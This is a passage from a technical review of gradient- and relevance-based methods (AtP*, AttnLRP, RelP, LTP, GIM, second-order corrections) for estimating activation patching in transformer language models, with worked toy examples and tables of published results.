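|---|---|---|
| City | "City: Barcelona Country:" → "Spain" | Beijing and China |
| IOI | "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" → "Jessica" | Ashley gives the drink |
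| Random | A fragment of text from The Pile, Pythia's training data | An unrelated fragment |
| IOI, 120 pairs | The same kind of sentence with six names | A third name gives the drink |
| "a" or "an", 100 pairs | A sentence that needs "a" before a noun such as "boat" | A noun that needs "an", such as "apple" |

The random pair is a deliberately hard case. The other pairs each change one controlled detail, so their effects may stay within a small part of the model where a linear approximation works unusually well.

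The measure of success was the *cost of verified recall*, the number of forward passes needed to compute the estimates and then check nodes in ranked order, one pass each, until all K nodes with the largest true effects have been checked. For example, suppose the estimates take four passes and the three most important nodes have estimated ranks 1, 2 and 40. Finding the top two takes 4 + 2 = 6 passes, and finding the top three takes 4 + 40 = 44. A perfect ranking that took no passes to compute would need K passes.

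This measure reflects how researchers would use AtP, but one badly misplaced node can dominate it. Kramár and colleagues therefore also measured the compute needed to find 90% of the top K. To compare models, they summarised each compute curve as a multiple of what a perfect ranking would need. They used a geometric mean that gives the top 10 nodes about as much influence as the next 90.

### Searching without gradients

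AtP should beat patching nodes in random order, so we learn little from that comparison alone. Kramár and colleagues also designed three stronger alternatives, which patch many nodes at once. All three assume that the effect of patching a set of nodes is roughly the sum of the effects of patching each node separately.

| Method | How it looks for important nodes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Patches single nodes in random order | A result for one node gives no information about the others |
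| Subsampling | Patches random sets and scores each node by the mean effect of sets that contain it minus the mean effect of sets that don't | Needs many sets, and interactions between nodes bias the scores |
| Blocks | Patches fixed groups of 2 to 250 nodes, then tests the members of the strongest groups one by one | Small groups take long to screen, large ones take long to search |
| Hierarchical | Splits each promising group into three, then splits again | Opposite effects in the same group can cancel |

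The hierarchical search works best when only one node has any effect. Each level then takes three passes to find the right third, so finding one node among 2.7 billion would take about 3 × log₃(2.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 60 passes. Real effects are spread over many nodes, so the search has to follow many branches.

Plain AtP found important nodes with less compute than any of these methods, and AtP* improved on it further. On the city prompt in Pythia-12B, AtP*'s QK fix produced most of the improvement for attention nodes, while its GradDrop fix recovered the worst false negatives among neurons. The compute needed for 90% recall showed that AtP* still missed only a small minority of important nodes. On the random prompt pair, AtP and AtP* were only somewhat less effective, which suggests that they don't depend on carefully matched prompts.

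GradDrop mattered less with many prompt pairs. Cancellation tends to affect a node on one prompt but not on another, so averaging the sizes of the estimates over prompts can recover the node without GradDrop. GradDrop's extra backward passes also made AtP* look worse than AtP with only the QK fix in some of the summary comparisons.

Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP* for a single prompt pair. Over many pairs, they suggest AtP with the QK fix for attention nodes and plain AtP for neurons. For whole layers, they are less confident in any gradient method and suggest ordinary patching. If that takes too many passes, they prefer Blocks for one prompt pair and subsampling for many. Subsampling can draw a new pair for every set, whereas Blocks has to repeat its search on each pair.

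### How large could a missed effect be?

Verification shows that the top-ranked nodes matter but doesn't measure the effects of the rest. To bound those effects, Kramár and colleagues reuse subsampling as a diagnostic. They set aside the 1,024 nodes with the highest AtP* scores and patch random subsets of the others. For each remaining node, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't.

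Statistical tests usually take no effect as the null hypothesis, but this one takes an effect of at least θ, which the researcher may be able to reject with enough data. Suppose subsets with a certain node have an average effect of 0.31 and those without it 0.30, and the standard error of the difference is 0.005. The estimated effect is 0.01, and at 99% confidence we can reject any effect above about 0.01 + 2.33 × 0.005 = 0.022. Using four times as many subsets halves the standard error, which lowers the bound to about 0.016 if the averages stay the same.

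The overall bound is the smallest θ that the test can reject for every remaining node, so the node with the weakest evidence determines it. Because every test must reject, testing many nodes needs no correction for multiple comparisons. An ordinary search for effects does need one, since a single false alarm is enough to produce a wrong discovery.

Each random subset provides data on all the nodes at once, so the diagnostic scales well. Over many prompt pairs, it takes much less compute than verifying 1,024 nodes on each pair, though it is relatively more compute-intensive for a single pair. In one example from Kramár and colleagues, the diagnostic detected the largest missed node fairly early. In another, where no large node was missing, the bound kept tightening as they added samples.

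The guarantee depends on the assumption that the effects of nodes add up. Kramár and colleagues show that if nodes interact in pairs, the estimate for a node is off by p times the sum of its interactions, where p is the probability of including each node in a subset. They kept p at 1% or 3% when using subsampling as a search method, because larger values did worse. The bound also applies only to single nodes, so it does not rule out redundant nodes that matter together.

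### Results that may not transfer

Kramár and colleagues use the example of the 70-billion-parameter model to argue for AtP, but the largest model they tested has 12 billion parameters. They expect their results to apply to other language models but say they cannot rule out different behaviour, especially at the largest scale or in unusual architectures. They also tested few kinds of prompts and did not check whether AtP* finds the same heads as earlier manual studies of circuits.

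The study's results are about ranks. The researchers did not measure how closely the estimated effects match the true ones, or how many false positives there were, because verification corrects both. The study therefore did not test whether AtP scores can be read as effect sizes without verification.

On the 120 IOI pairs in Pythia-12B, the AtP* ranking looked notably worse when the researchers measured effects by restoring clean activations instead of removing them. They had no satisfactory explanation for this. Their choice of log probability as the metric seems to matter less than the direction of patching, since the ranking held up with other metrics.

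Even a perfect estimate would have the same limits as activation patching. If later layers compensate for the loss of a head, its total effect is small, so it gets a low score even though the intact model uses it. The direct effect would identify such a head, and computing it for every node takes little compute. But it is 0 for any node that affects the output only through later layers, including every node before the final token position. Kramár and colleagues also saw some nodes that responded to only one name, and these score low when averaged over the full set of IOI sentences.

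More recent evidence confirms that accuracy varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in models that control robots from images and written instructions. In one of these models, π0.5, the correlation between the two methods was 0.089, indistinguishable from 0. For changes to directions in the instructions, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of all, but activation patching gave a negative one. For the other types of change, the estimates were reasonable in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones, although Nanda had expected the approximation to work best near the end of a network. The comparison scored whole layers, and both Nanda and Kramár et al. had warned that the linear approximation might fail for these.

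## Relevance propagation in transformers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), like attribution patching, scores every unit in one backward pass. The pass carries shares of the output score instead of gradients. It divides the score among the units of the last hidden layer, then divides each unit's share, called its relevance, among the units below it, and so on down to the input. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015, before transformers existed, and several parts of a transformer need their own rules.

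### Rules for a linear layer

Suppose unit j adds up contributions from the units below it. Unit i contributes cᵢⱼ = aᵢ × wᵢⱼ, its activation times a weight, and the sum of all contributions and the bias is zⱼ. The 0-rule divides the relevance of j in proportion to the contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (cᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ.

In the toy network at x = 2, the output is 1, so g starts with a relevance of 1. A ReLU passes its relevance on unchanged. The sum inside g is h1 − h2 = 2 − 1 = 1, so h1 gets 2/1 × 1 = 2 and h2 gets −1/1 × 1 = −1. One layer further down:

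- h1 passes its 2 to x.
- The sum inside h2 is x − 1 = 2 − 1 = 1, so h2 passes 2/1 × (−1) = −2 to x and −1/1 × (−1) = 1 to its bias.

The input x receives a relevance of 0 and the bias receives 1. The total is still 1 because Bach and colleagues count each bias as an extra neuron whose activation is always 1. Relevance conservation means that the relevance in every layer adds up to the same total, but it does not guarantee that this total reaches the inputs. Here x receives no relevance, although the output rose only because x moved from 0 to 2.

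The plain gradient failed in the same way and for the same reason. Dividing a ReLU's output by its input gives 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, the same values as its slope. The 0-rule therefore gives the same result as activation × gradient in a network of linear layers and ReLUs.

Two variants of the 0-rule make the scores less noisy. The ε-rule adds a constant ε to zⱼ, with the same sign as zⱼ, which prevents division by numbers close to 0. The γ-rule gives extra weight to contributions that agree with the sign of the sum. If zⱼ is positive, it adds γ times each positive contribution to the numerator, and γ times their total to the denominator:

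Rᵢ = Σⱼ (cᵢⱼ + γ × cᵢⱼ⁺) / (zⱼ + γ × Σₖ cₖⱼ⁺) × Rⱼ,

where c⁺ is c if c is positive and 0 otherwise. The table applies each rule to g.

| Rule | Relevance of h1 | Relevance of h2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-rule | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| ε-rule, ε = 0.25 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1 |
| γ-rule, γ → ∞ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In practice ε is much smaller and absorbs almost no relevance. The last row conserves relevance exactly but gives h2 a score of 0, even though setting h2 to 0 would double the output. Conservation rules out some ways of dividing the relevance but allows many others.

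### What breaks in a transformer

*Normalisation.* Making the whole residual stream 1% larger barely changes the output of LayerNorm or RMSNorm, because both divide the stream by its size. Activation × gradient, summed over the stream, is therefore close to 0, and nearly all the relevance goes to a constant term that belongs to no unit. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) cites a formula for the share lost, which is 99.9999% with typical settings. The usual remedy, which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, is to treat the size as a constant, so that normalisation becomes linear. Kramár and colleagues had kept the ordinary gradient here because it is more accurate for small changes, but relevance has to account for the whole activation, which is a large change.

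*Activation functions.* Transformers often use GELU or SiLU, which are smooth alternatives to ReLU. GELU multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1. The identity rule passes relevance through unchanged, which is equivalent to treating Φ(x) as a constant. At x = −0.75, GELU outputs −0.17 but its slope is only about 0.001, so the gradient estimate of the effect of moving x to 0 is almost zero. With Φ fixed at 0.227, the estimate is 0.75 × 0.227 = 0.17, which is exact. For GELU, the identity rule is DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a baseline of 0.

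In an attention head, both the weights and the values depend on the residual stream. Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants. This makes the head linear, so all its relevance goes to the values and none to the queries and keys.

In Llama, Gemma and many other recent models, the MLP layer multiplies two numbers for each neuron, one of which acts as a gate. If the numbers are 3 and 4, their product is 12, and activation × gradient assigns a relevance of 12 to each, for a total of 24. The half-rule assigns 6 to each, so it conserves relevance. However, setting either number to zero would lower the product by 12, so the half-rule underestimates the effect of removing just one.

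*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) lists a simple way to implement each rule. Software for training networks can mark a number as a constant, so the forward pass uses it as usual but the backward pass ignores how it depends on the input.

| Part | What it computes | What the backward pass treats as constant |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer, 0-rule | Weighted sum plus bias | Nothing |
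| Normalisation | Stream ÷ its size | The size |
| GELU or SiLU | x × factor(x) | The factor |
| Attention | Weights × values | The weights |
| Multiplicative gate | Product of two numbers | Half of the product |

With these changes, LRP is an ordinary backward pass through a slightly altered network. The pass produces a modified gradient for each unit, and multiplying it by the unit's activation gives the relevance.

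### AttnLRP's treatment of attention

Holding the attention weights constant leaves out the queries and keys, which determine where a head looks. Achtibat and colleagues wanted to score these as well. AttnLRP first divides the relevance of each product of an attention weight and a value equally between the two factors. This is their Shapley split, with 0 as the value of a missing factor. It then passes the half that belongs to the weights through the softmax:

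relevance of score i = score i × (relevance of weight i − weight i × total relevance of all the weights).

Finally, it divides the relevance of each score equally between query and key.

Suppose a query has scores of 2 and 0 for two tokens, which gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the larger weight receives a relevance of 1. The score of 2 gets 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the score of 0 gets nothing. The remaining 0.76 goes to a constant term. Achtibat and colleagues justify this term by noting that a softmax over N scores of 0 still outputs 1/N, which no score can account for.

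Two variants avoid the loss by conserving total relevance. One spreads the constant term evenly over the scores, and the other passes each weight's relevance straight to its score. Both can give relevance to a score of exactly 0, and the rule for the layer below then divides by that 0. On one prompt to Llama 2, these variants produced relevances as large as 10¹⁵ in magnitude, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

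AttnLRP has the same weakness that led Kramár and colleagues to the QK fix. If the larger score is 8 instead of 2, its weight is 0.9997 and it receives a relevance of only 8 × 0.0003, or about 0.003. A head that attends almost entirely to one token therefore passes almost no relevance to its queries and keys. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient vanishes in this case and rely on the values to carry the relevance.

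### Removing tokens in order of relevance

To test the scores, Achtibat and colleagues replaced input tokens or pixels with 0 in order of relevance and tracked the logit being explained. The logit should fall quickly when the most relevant inputs are removed first and slowly when the least relevant are. They measured faithfulness as the area between the two curves. For two other models, they used SQuAD v2, a reading test in which the answer's position in the passage is known, and counted how often the most relevant token was part of the answer. Higher is better in every column.

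| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | Llama 2-7B, film reviews | Llama 2-7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, SQuAD | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Attention rollout × gradient | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| LRP, attention weights constant | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
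| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP leads or ties in every column, but only partly because of how it treats attention. On the vision transformer, AttnLRP used the γ-rule in linear layers outside attention. When Achtibat and colleagues applied the same rule to LRP with constant attention weights, its score rose from 2.53 to 6.06, so the γ-rule accounts for nearly all of AttnLRP's advantage there. On Llama 2, using AttnLRP's rules only for attention raised the constant-weight version's score to 2.09 on film reviews and 9.49 on Wikipedia, about half of the total gain. The rest came from the multiplicative gates, where the constant-weight version passed relevance through only one of the two factors.

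These tests concern inputs. The same pass also computes the relevances of hidden units, but the evidence for those is anecdotal. Achtibat and colleagues gave Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft language model, the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which it completed with "Arctic". Among the most relevant MLP neurons was neuron 3948 in layer 17, which responds most strongly to sentences about cold and promotes words such as "freezing". For a prompt about children and sugar, the most relevant neuron was neuron 5687 in layer 18, which promotes words about sweets. When they switched off the cold neuron and strongly amplified the sweets neuron, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store".

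This shows that the sweets neuron can steer the model. It is weaker evidence about the ranking, because the two interventions happened together and strong amplification may push the output towards whatever a neuron promotes. A comparison with neurons chosen by gradient, or by activation alone, would have tested whether relevance was needed to find such neurons.

### One function, two sets of scores

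You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, proved that AttnLRP's rule for products violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function get the same scores. Their example is the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24:

| Order of multiplication | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
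| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose three numbers have a product of 24. Each multiplication splits its relevance equally between its two inputs, so the two numbers multiplied first each get half as much as the third. Yet setting any of the three to 0 would lower the product by 24, whatever the order of multiplication. DeepLIFT had a similar problem when one hidden unit in a network was replaced with two square roots.

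You and colleagues then trained a small attention network without a softmax on 14 × 14-pixel images of handwritten digits. Without the softmax, the network can multiply queries, keys and values in either order and produce the same outputs. AttnLRP's pixel scores for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79, while integrated gradients gave identical scores. But identical scores are not necessarily accurate. Integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out scores, which measure how the output changes when single pixels are removed, against 0.07 and −0.07 for AttnLRP in the two orders. The softmax in a standard transformer prevents this reordering, so the experiment shows a defect in AttnLRP's rule but does not measure how much harm it does in standard transformers.

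The second part of the study removed single tokens from the input of BERT, an older language model that You and colleagues had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. The first column for each dataset gives the correlation with the leave-one-out scores. The second gives the gap between the results of removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant tokens first, similar to the measure that Achtibat and colleagues used.

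| Method | SST (short), correlation | SST, gap | IMDB (long), correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| LRP, attention weights constant | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On short sentences, holding the attention weights constant more than doubled the agreement with single removals. Switching to constant weights in one layer at a time helped most in the middle and later layers. You and colleagues conclude that AttnLRP's softmax rule is a major source of error. On long reviews, the two versions hardly differed.

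On IMDB, however, the gap columns show that both versions of LRP ordered the tokens for cumulative removal far better than exact leave-one-out scores did. A long review expresses its verdict many times, so removing one token changes little and poorly predicts the effect of removing many. A method can therefore be wrong about single removals and still produce the better ranking for cumulative removal. The two papers disagree about constant attention weights partly because their tests differ in this way, and partly because one used BERT and the other Llama 2.

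### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) uses LRP to estimate the results of activation patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues take the first-order estimate and replace its gradient with LRP's modified gradient, which they call the propagation coefficient ρ:

score = (activation on the clean prompt − activation on the contrast prompt) × ρ.

(They subtract in the opposite order, which doesn't affect the correlations below.) RelP takes as much compute as attribution patching and, unlike plain LRP, needs a contrast prompt. Conservation applies to activation × ρ, so RelP's scores don't have to sum to any particular value.

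In their experiments, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues held the normalisation size and the GELU or SiLU factor constant and used the 0-rule for linear layers. They added the half-rule in Qwen2 and Gemma 2, the only models they tested that have multiplicative gates, and used no special rule for attention. On GPT-2 and Pythia, RelP therefore differs from attribution patching only in how it handles normalisation and the activation function. The toy network has neither normalisation nor GELU, so RelP gives the same wrong estimate of 2 for h1 as attribution patching does.

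A constant factor is not guaranteed to be more accurate than the gradient. In the GELU example, it gave the exact contribution when the input moved from −0.75 to 0. If the contrast prompt moves the input to −1.5 instead, the output changes from −0.17 to −0.10, a contribution of −0.07. The gradient gives an estimate of roughly 0, and the constant factor gives +0.17, which has the wrong sign.

The accuracy of RelP and attribution patching therefore has to be compared by experiment. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did this on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, in which the contrast prompt swaps the two names. They used a logit difference as the metric and scored the residual stream and the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers. Each table cell gives the Pearson correlation with activation patching for attribution patching first and RelP second, rounded to two decimals.

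| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
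| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

RelP is better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The most striking difference is for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where attribution patching has a correlation of 0.006 and RelP has 0.956. A Pearson correlation is sensitive to outliers, so a few badly misjudged layers may account for much of that difference. The first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small is one such layer, as Nanda had already noticed.

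For attention outputs, the gap between RelP and attribution patching is small, within 0.04 in six of the eight models, and attribution patching does slightly better in GPT-2 Small. A small gap is expected because RelP had no special rule for attention outputs. Both methods do poorly on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the study. RelP may therefore be less reliable on larger models, although one model isn't enough to separate the effect of size from that of architecture.

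The study also tests attribution patching on whole layers and the residual stream, where it was known to be weakest and where there are few enough targets to patch exactly. A fast estimate is most useful for individual heads and neurons, which the IOI experiment did not score.

In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used smaller units, neurons and sparse autoencoder features, to find circuits in Pythia-70M that match verbs to singular or plural subjects. They selected units on 300 examples, mean-ablated the others, and measured how much of the model's performance remained on 100 new examples. RelP's circuits did about as well as those found with ten steps of integrated gradients, and somewhat better for neurons, with roughly a tenth as many backward passes. The evaluation left out the first third of the network, where the distance to the output is greatest and estimates are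 most likely to fail.

### Layer-wise Target Propagation

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) introduces LTP, a method that starts with the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of the answer token. LTP carries this direction backwards through the layers to obtain an "effective target" at every position. A unit's score is the dot product of its output with this target. LTP needs one forward pass, one backward pass and no contrast prompt.

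LTP holds the normalisation size constant, as LRP does, and follows AttnLRP's approach to the softmax. It adds adjustable weights for the routes through each layer. By default, half of the attention signal goes through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys, while the two factors of a gate get half each. AttnLRP's equal splits produce the same shares, so the default version of LTP is closely related to AttnLRP.

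Jantsch and colleagues ranked all the heads and MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then zero-ablated either the top-ranked units or all the others. They did this at many cut-offs and summarised how much of the answer's probability in the intact model remained. The total below is the summary for keeping the top units minus the summary for removing them.

| Ranking | Factual prompts | IOI |
|---|---|---|
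| Random | 7.78 | 5.69 |
| Gradient | 27.34 | 30.95 |
| Attribution patching | 81.39 | 84.39 |
| Heads by size of activation | 92.77 | 92.92 |
| LTP | 123.50 | 86.87 |

On IOI, ranking heads by activation size beat LTP. Jantsch and colleagues reply that LTP's top units restore the answer sooner and push its probability above 140% of the original, before units that suppress the answer lower it again. But a circuit that exceeds the model's own output does not reproduce the model's behaviour. In the toy network, keeping h1 without h2 likewise gave 2 instead of 1. The same objection applies to the score of 123.50 on factual prompts, since a circuit that matched the model perfectly could not score above 100. The comparison also leaves out AttnLRP and RelP, the two methods most similar to LTP.

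A direct comparison of LTP with activation patching is more informative. Across the model's 1,024 attention heads on 200 IOI prompts, the two methods' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.80, and 14 of their top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation was only 0.39 over all heads, but 0.905 among those with a real effect. Jantsch and colleagues attribute the lower figure to about 900 heads with almost no effect, whose order is mostly noise. On long reading passages, LTP took 129 seconds and activation patching took 5,371.

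LTP does not conserve relevance, because the softmax rule loses some in every layer. Jantsch and colleagues describe the loss of about 2.3% per layer as small. If each layer loses 2.3% of the original logit, 32 layers lose about 74%, which fits the gap of 0.73 they measured at the input. The scores may still rank units well, but they no longer add up to the whole output.

### Language-specific neurons and single cells

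*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) uses AttnLRP to look for neurons that a multilingual model needs for one language. For each MLP neuron in Llama 2-7B, it collects relevances over many texts in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. It then selects neurons whose relevance has high kurtosis in one language, meaning it is concentrated in a few extreme values, and low kurtosis in the others. Le and Li zero-ablated the selected neurons and tested the model on a multiple-choice benchmark in each language. The table gives accuracy in percent; guessing would score 25.

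| Ablated neurons | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Selected for English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Selected for Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Selected for Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Random, same number as for Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

Removing the Vietnamese neurons reduced Vietnamese accuracy to the level of guessing, but it also lowered the English score by more than 10 points. The selection failed for Chinese, since removing the chosen neurons harmed Vietnamese more than Chinese, and removing random neurons harmed Chinese more than removing the chosen ones did. Le and Li nevertheless claim a consistent advantage over their baselines. Their other baseline, which selects neurons by how often they are active, barely changed any score. CRANE differs from this baseline in using both relevance and kurtosis, so the experiment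 does not show which of the two made the difference.

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, applied LRP to models that identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. Some of these models build on the language models Pythia or Gemma 2, and others on scGPT, a transformer designed for gene data. Gemma 2 has multiplicative gates and Pythia doesn't, so even the models built on these two need somewhat different LRP rules. In every model, high-relevance genes included known markers of the predicted cell type more often than chance or the level of gene activity would explain. For subtypes of blood cells, the match was better when the prediction was correct. This supports the scores only indirectly, since a model could identify cells correctly from genes that biologists do not count as markers. The scores also measure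 the relevance of input genes, not hidden units.

### Choosing rules by their results

Achtibat and colleagues derive their rules from Taylor expansions, which leave open where to expand and what to do with the constant term. They expand the softmax around the current scores and keep the constant term, but expand normalisation around 0 and omit it. They make these choices largely because the alternatives lose nearly all the relevance or produce enormous numbers. For vision transformers, they recommend tuning γ to the model and dataset, and suggest skipping the softmax rule for these models when compute is limited, because it makes little difference.

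The best set of rules has varied across later experiments. Treating attention weights as constant did worse than AttnLRP on Llama 2 but better on short sentences in BERT. RelP did well without an attention rule, although Rezaei Jafari and colleagues themselves describe such a rule as necessary for conservation. Jantsch and colleagues varied LTP's weights and found that scores for input tokens were best when 50–70% of the signal went through values and the ungated factor, while scores for heads and neurons were best at about 20%.

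Choosing rules by their results is legitimate when the goal is to estimate activation patching, because the estimates can be compared with an exact answer. Researchers can choose the rules on some prompts and models and check them on others. RelP does fairly well by this standard. Its rules stayed the same across four model families, except for an extra rule where gates required one, though it was tested mostly on a single task. A γ tuned on one dataset has to be tested on another.

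No experiment gives the correct shares when dividing the output among units, so the case for a particular division depends on the argument for its rules. Conservation alone does not determine the shares. In the same network, the 0-rule gives h1 and h2 relevances of 2 and −1, while the γ-rule can give them 1 and 0, which have the same total. Whether h2 is said to have opposed the output or had no part in it therefore depends on the choice of rule.

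## Measuring and correcting the errors of attribution patching

Attribution patching overestimates the effect of h1 in the toy network by a factor of two, and the score alone doesn't reveal the error. Researchers disagree about what causes such errors. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, point to the softmax, which can hide important attention scores from the gradient. Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang, in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (June 2026), point to curvature in the part of the network after the unit. Guided-AP, a method from October 2026, measures the effects of a few units exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the other estimates, without assuming a cause.

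### Softmax redistribution and GIM

The attention weights of a head add up to 1, so lowering one raises the others. In an example from Edin and colleagues, a head gives three tokens the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The tokens' values are 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. If we remove the first token's score, the softmax moves its weight to the second token and the output is still 1. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. The output changes only if we remove both scores.

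The gradient misses these scores too. Let sⱼ be the attention weight on token j and gⱼ the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight. The gradient with respect to the token's score, before the softmax, is

sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ × (gⱼ − gₖ).

If all the tokens with sizeable weights contribute similarly, the differences between their gradients are close to 0. The other tokens may contribute differently, but their weights are tiny. So the gradient vanishes even though no single weight is near 1. The AtP* paper dealt with a different case, in which the softmax gives one token nearly all the weight.

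In this example, the gradient correctly estimates the result of activation patching, because replacing one score alone has no effect. The remedy, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), instead estimates the effect of changing interacting parts together.

GIM leaves the forward pass alone and changes the backward pass in three ways:

1. It recomputes the attention weights at a temperature of 2, which means halving all the scores before the softmax. This flattens the weights. If they are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, with the same values as before, the formula gives the first score a gradient of 0.495 × 0.01 = 0.005. The flattened weights are 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the formula then gives 0.031.
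2. It treats the size used in normalisation as a constant.
3. It halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two computed quantities: queries and keys, attention weights and values, and the two factors of an MLP gate.

The last two changes are also rules of relevance propagation. Edin and colleagues justify the halving with an example in which an input X = 3 produces a query of 4 × 3 = 12 and a key of 5 × 3 = 15, whose product is 180. The gradient of the product with respect to X is 120, so the first-order estimate of the effect of setting X to 0 is 3 × 120 = 360. Halving this estimate gives the correct value of 180.

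The halving works here because the replacement value is 0. If X falls only to 2, the product falls by 100, while the ordinary estimate is 120 and the halved one is 60. As in relevance propagation, halving also credits a unit that affects only one of the two factors with half its true effect. Edin and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and call the correction an oversimplification.

To see how common self-repair is, they looked for important attention patterns in which at least two weights exceeded 0.01 and had nearly equal gradients. They found such patterns in every input, between 65 and 1,200 on average depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest scores together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. But they selected patterns with nearly equal gradients, the condition under which their proof predicts self-repair, so this confirms the mechanism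 but doesn't show how much it distorts the scores of typical units.

GIM takes about as much compute as attribution patching, and on a public circuit benchmark it had the highest average score of the methods tested on every model and task. To find out which of GIM's changes made it accurate, Edin and colleagues removed them one at a time. For this test they scored input tokens, which takes less compute than scoring circuits. Comprehensiveness is the average relative drop in the output as they replace the most relevant tokens first, and sufficiency is the drop as they replace the least relevant first. The table averages their results over five models and six datasets.

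| Version | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the higher temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without constant normalisation | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Most of GIM's advantage on this test comes from the two rules it shares with relevance propagation. The higher temperature contributes least, though it is the only new change and the only one aimed at attention self-repair. Edin and colleagues expect the results to hold for hidden units because the gradient computation is the same, but they did not repeat the test on them.

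### The second-order term

Zhang and Wang keep the original goal of predicting what happens when one unit alone changes. Let M(a) be the metric as a function of one unit's activation a, with the other units in its layer fixed and all later layers recomputed. Let a′ be the replacement value and d = a − a′. The contribution is M(a) − M(a′), and a Taylor expansion around a gives

M(a) − M(a′) = d × M′(a) − ½ × d² × M″(a) − remainder.

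The first term is the first-order estimate. The second is the correction, which depends on how quickly the gradient changes as the activation moves. (Zhang and Wang subtract in the opposite order, so their correction has a plus sign.)

For example, let M(a) = a², with a = 3 and a′ = 1. The true contribution is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient is 6 and d is 2, so the first-order estimate is 12. The second derivative is 2, so the correction is ½ × 4 × 2 = 4. Subtracting it gives 12 − 4 = 8, which equals the true contribution.

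A head's output is a vector, so its second derivatives form a Hessian matrix H, and d² × M″ becomes dᵀHd. For a head with 128 dimensions, the Hessian has 16,384 entries. A well-known trick avoids computing them all:

1. Run a backward pass to get the gradient, and keep the record of how the software computed it.
2. Take the dot product of the gradient with d, treating d as a constant. The result is a single number.
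3. Run a second backward pass from that number. This gives Hd, the Hessian-vector product.
4. Take the dot product of Hd with d.

### Several small steps

One correction is not enough when the activation moves a long way. For example, if M(a) = a³, a = 2 and a′ = 0, the true contribution is 8. The gradient and the second derivative at a = 2 are both 12, so the first-order estimate is 24, and subtracting the second-order correction of 24 gives 0.

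The multi-step version divides the change in activation into K equal steps. It applies the corrected estimate to the first step, moves the activation to the end of that step, computes a new gradient and Hessian-vector product there, and repeats until the activation reaches its replacement value. In the example, two steps give 6 + 0 = 6 and five give 7.68. The error falls from 8 with one step to 2 with two and 0.32 with five, in proportion to 1/K².

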